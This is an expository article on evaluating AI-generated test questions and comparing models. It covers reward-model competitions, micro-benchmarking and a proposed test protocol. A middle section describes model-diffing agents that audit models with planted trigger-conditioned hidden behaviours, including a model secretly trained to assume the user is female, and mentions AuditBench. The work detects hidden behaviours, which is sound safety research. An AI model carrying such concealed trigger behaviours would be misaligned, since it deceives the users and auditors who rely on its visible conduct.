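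Controversial pairs were also harder for people. At least nine out of ten people agreed on 52% of the random pairs but only 37% of the controversial pairs of real sentences. A test that relies on human judges therefore needs several judges per question and a check that they are paying attention. In this study, each person also saw 12 pairs in which one sentence was a scrambled copy of the other, and the researchers replaced 21 people who got more than one wrong.

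### Competitions between models and between evaluators

Two different responses to an open-ended request can both be good. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, which compared eight chat models, all now outdated. For each pair of models, a program searched a large pool for the instructions that produced the least similar responses. People then chose the better response or declared a tie. A tie could mean that both models had done well or that both had failed, in different ways. Either way, the disagreement contributes little to the ranking, so the share of ties is a useful measure of how much of the disagreement is uninformative.

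The same selection rule can keep finding one type of failure, so the researchers penalized instructions similar to those already chosen.

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar competition to compare *reward models*. A reward model scores how good a response is, and developers use these scores to train language models. Two reward models disagree when they prefer different responses to the same prompt, and a judge can settle the disagreement by choosing between the responses.

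The competition started with 1,000 prompts and five responses to each, written by different language models. Ten reward models scored every response, and the program rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B and two responses a₁ and a₂, it then calculated

|[s_A(a₁) − s_A(a₂)] − [s_B(a₁) − s_B(a₂)]|

where s is the rescaled score. It kept the ten cases with the largest values for each of the 45 pairs of reward models, which made 450 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better response in each. A reward model won a dispute when Claude agreed with it and not with its opponent, and a standard statistical model turned the wins into a ranking.

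Three specialists in language processing also judged 200 of the selected cases, and their majority verdict matched Claude's in 94.5% of them. Using Claude as the judge therefore probably did not change the ranking much.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked first, agreeing with Claude in 91.6% of its cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked last, at 24.9%, although it ranks much higher on RewardBench 2, a standard test with a fixed set of labelled responses. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed tests may overestimate how well this model handles new and contentious cases.

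These percentages measure only how each reward model did against the other nine, although the researchers describe them as a measure of absolute reliability. When two models prefer opposite responses, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so the average across all the models has to be 50% however good they are. The ten published rates average 49.9%. A model that wins only a quarter of its disputes with strong opponents might still be right about most ordinary pairs of responses.

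The selection rule may also have affected the ranking. Suppose A prefers one response by 0.8 and B prefers the other by 0.1. The total is 0.9, so the program would choose this case over one where each model prefers a different response by 0.4. If strong preferences are more often right, A will usually win such disputes. A reward model with one extremely high or low score would often have the weaker preference, because the rescaling shrinks all its other differences. Repeating the competition with scores converted to ranks would show how much this matters.

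As a control, the researchers chose ten random cases for each pair of reward models. Over five runs, the resulting rankings varied much more than rankings from cases chosen for disagreement, partly because a random case can't produce a winner if both reward models prefer the same response. Selecting for disagreement therefore makes a ranking more repeatable, but a biased selection rule could also produce the same ranking every time.

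Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of the selected cases. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.568 to 0.599, but its safety score fell from 0.780 to 0.764. They compared the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether 4,500 randomly chosen cases would have helped as much.

### Models whose differences are known

Human judges can say which model is right about a question, but they can't tell whether the questions miss an important difference between the models. Testing for that requires models whose differences the researchers already know.

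Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes such a test. A *diffing agent* is a language model that writes prompts for two other models and looks for systematic differences in their replies. The researchers steered it with instructions rather than training it on a reward. It has up to ten turns and can request up to five replies from each model at a time. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to check how much each model's own replies vary. At the end, it reports either a difference or that it found none.

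The researchers first gave the agent two identical models, so any difference it reported was false. They describe the rate of false reports as generally low, and expect it would fall further if one agent proposed differences and another checked them. Separate checking matters because an agent that looks at many patterns will find some by chance. If it tests ten independent patterns at the usual 5% significance level, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

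Designers can run the same check on a disagreement reward by making all the answering models copies of one model. The true JSD is then zero for every question, so any reward that remains after correcting for bias is noise.

The researchers then planted differences by giving one of the two models an extra instruction, such as never to use the letter "e", only when the prompt met a condition, such as containing quotation marks. They combined three behaviours with seven conditions, or *triggers*. The agent earned up to 0.5 for identifying the trigger and up to 0.5 for identifying the behaviour. A correct but too narrow description of either earned 0.25.

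In one case, the model replied in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent reported the trigger as prompts of under about 175 characters, and got full marks. The agent was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger, although the researchers caution that this may reflect the behaviours and triggers they chose. Some triggers were also rarer than others among the agent's 50 starting prompts. Four of these prompts mentioned an animal, and none contained a spelling mistake. To find the spelling trigger, the agent had to write a misspelled prompt itself, which a method that only selects from a fixed pool can't do.

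To find out whether the second model helped, the researchers gave a nearly identical agent access to the altered model alone. They used subtler behaviours for this test, such as writing about 10% more or changing the indentation of Python code. The agent with two models almost always scored higher. In one case, the altered model changed its indentation when an animal was mentioned. The agent with two models found the change in indentation but not the trigger, and scored 0.5. The agent with one model reported that nearly all dogs and cats in the model's stories were named Barnaby, and scored zero. The model may well have had that habit, but without a second model the agent couldn't tell which habits were new.

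The agent did worse with a version of Gemma 2 that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is female. The agent reported several differences from the original model. The altered model gave shorter replies with less formatting, and it no longer identified itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations. These differences seemed real when Google DeepMind's researchers checked a few of them, but none concerned the user's gender. The researchers attribute this result to the altered model's training, which had changed other behaviour that was easier to notice.

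This explanation is plausible, but the result is still a failure if the goal is to find the hidden behaviour. Ordinary training also has side effects, so the problem is likely to arise outside the laboratory. The result comes from a single altered model. AuditBench, a set of 56 models built for this kind of audit, would allow a much broader test. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses it to test two other methods.

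According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), methods that look inside models can report a feature as unique to one model when fine-tuning has only changed how that model represents it. The differences they report are therefore also hypotheses that need validation.

### Choosing what to compare the questions with

A question can look useful just because any extra information helps. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which tests language models on medical cases with missing evidence, therefore compares the evidence a model requests with a randomly chosen item from the same patient's hidden record. The difference in results measures the value of the model's choice.

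In the same experiments, models disagreed at least as often with complete evidence as with incomplete evidence, so disagreement is an unreliable sign that information is missing. Three models chose their next action in each test. At least two of them differed in 37 of the 50 tests with complete evidence (74%) and in 100 of the 150 tests with incomplete evidence (67%).

Random questions are often a strong control. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested methods that choose a small set of questions to stand in for a large benchmark. They used one group of models to choose the questions and another to test how well the questions worked. When two models differed by two percentage points on the full MMLU-Pro benchmark, no method ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time with ten questions. With 500 questions, several methods,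 including random choice, ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time. Random choice was already competitive at about 250. A test of chosen questions should therefore use as many questions as people will ask in practice, since an advantage over random choice at ten questions may disappear at 250.

A single random set can be misleading, however. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, found that most random subsets estimate models' full scores well, but a few are far off. They trace these large errors to the fact that models tend to find the same questions hard. A subset that happens to be easy therefore raises all their scores together. The typical size of this shared error is proportional to

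√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

where M is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their results across questions. If ρ is 0.3, going from ten models to an unlimited number reduces the error by only 10%. Adding models is thus a poor substitute for drawing several random sets.

Plain random questions are also too weak a control if the chosen questions differ from them in difficulty. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compares ways of choosing 32 tasks to predict how well a computer-use agent will do on a full set of 295. It tests each of nine agents on tasks chosen without that agent.

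| How the tasks were chosen | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| At random | 5.95 |
| At random, balanced by difficulty | 5.08 |
| Method inspired by item response theory | 8.08 |
| Energy-based selection, the best method | 4.42 |

Balancing the tasks by difficulty achieved 57% of the best method's improvement over random choice. Without that control, the best method would have seemed more than twice as valuable as it was. The method inspired by item response theory, the framework GETA also uses, did worse than random choice.

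Choosing and scoring questions on separate replies is just as important. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies language models from one-word answers. A program chose questions using half of each model's replies and tested them on the other half, then repeated this with the halves swapped. Ten chosen questions identified the right model 81.1% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. With 25 questions, the figures were 97.1% and 92.7%. Only four of the first ten questions chosen were the same for both halves, so chance strongly affected which questions were chosen. Because the same models supplied both halves, the chosen questions' advantage is probably smaller on new models.

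A comparison is also easier to interpret when only one thing changes. *DISCO* (2025) chooses test questions by disagreement between models, then uses a trained predictor to estimate each model's full score. Its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.987 with the true ranking, compared with 0.916 for random questions scored directly. Some of that gain may come from the predictor rather than the choice of questions.

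### A test protocol

A designer can combine these checks in one test of a trained question generator.

1. **Name the outcome before training.** Say what the questions should reveal and how far they must beat the controls. For clarifying questions, the outcome could be how often a person changes their verdict after learning the true answer. For practice problems, it could be the solver's accuracy on independent tests after the same amount of practice, which Selvendran and Zhang's comparison did not keep equal.
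2. **Hold out some answering models.** Test the questions on models that contributed nothing to the reward, preferably from other developers. AdAEM's main comparison used models whose answers had guided its search.
3. **Prepare two control sets.** Take random questions from the generator as it was before reinforcement learning, using the same prompts. Then select some of its questions to match the difficulty of the trained generator's questions, measured by the share that a separate group of models gets right. Draw each control set several times.
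4. **Run the identical-model check.** Score all the questions using copies of one model, and find out whether the trained generator's questions still earn a higher reward.
5. **Check validity without labels.** Mix the sets together and have people remove questions with no clear meaning, without knowing where each came from. If the outcome requires a correct answer, they should also remove questions that don't have one. Report how many they removed from each set.
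6. **Sample repeatedly.** Collect at least ten replies to each question from each held-out model. If the replies are also used to choose questions, score the chosen questions on different replies.
7. **Settle the answers independently.** Use a reliable document, a program or several people who don't know which model gave which answer. When estimating the uncertainty of the result, resample both the questions and the models.

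Suppose a designer wants questions that show which of two models is more accurate about facts. Several thousand questions with human-checked answers have already established which of two held-out models is better. The designer then gives both models 50 questions from each set and picks the one with more correct answers, tossing a coin if they tie. Only questions that exactly one model gets right can affect the choice. Here are some made-up results:

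| Source of the questions | Average reward (JSD) | Exactly one model right | Share of these won by the better model | Chance of picking the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator, random | 0.05 | 10 of 50 | 60% | 73% |
| Untrained generator, matched for difficulty | 0.12 | 20 of 50 | 60% | 81% |
| Trained generator | 0.40 | 24 of 50 | 52% | 58% |

The trained generator's questions earn eight times the reward of the random ones, and they still produce disagreement between models that weren't used to compute the reward. But the designer should count this result as a failure, because the better model wins barely half of the disputes, which makes these questions the worst set for the stated purpose. This could happen if many of the questions were so obscure that both models were guessing.

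For the trained generator's questions to do as well as the questions matched for difficulty, the better model would have to win about 59% of the 24 disputes. Measuring this share with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points takes about 200 disputes, so the designer should test roughly 420 of the generator's questions before deciding.

A less obvious failure would be a score of 79%, which is higher than the score for random questions but not for questions matched for difficulty. If two models are each right half the time, independently of each other, exactly one of them will be right on 50% of questions. If each is right 90% of the time, this falls to 18%. A generator can therefore raise its reward just by writing questions of medium difficulty, and the designer could get the same benefit by filtering the untrained generator's questions by difficulty.
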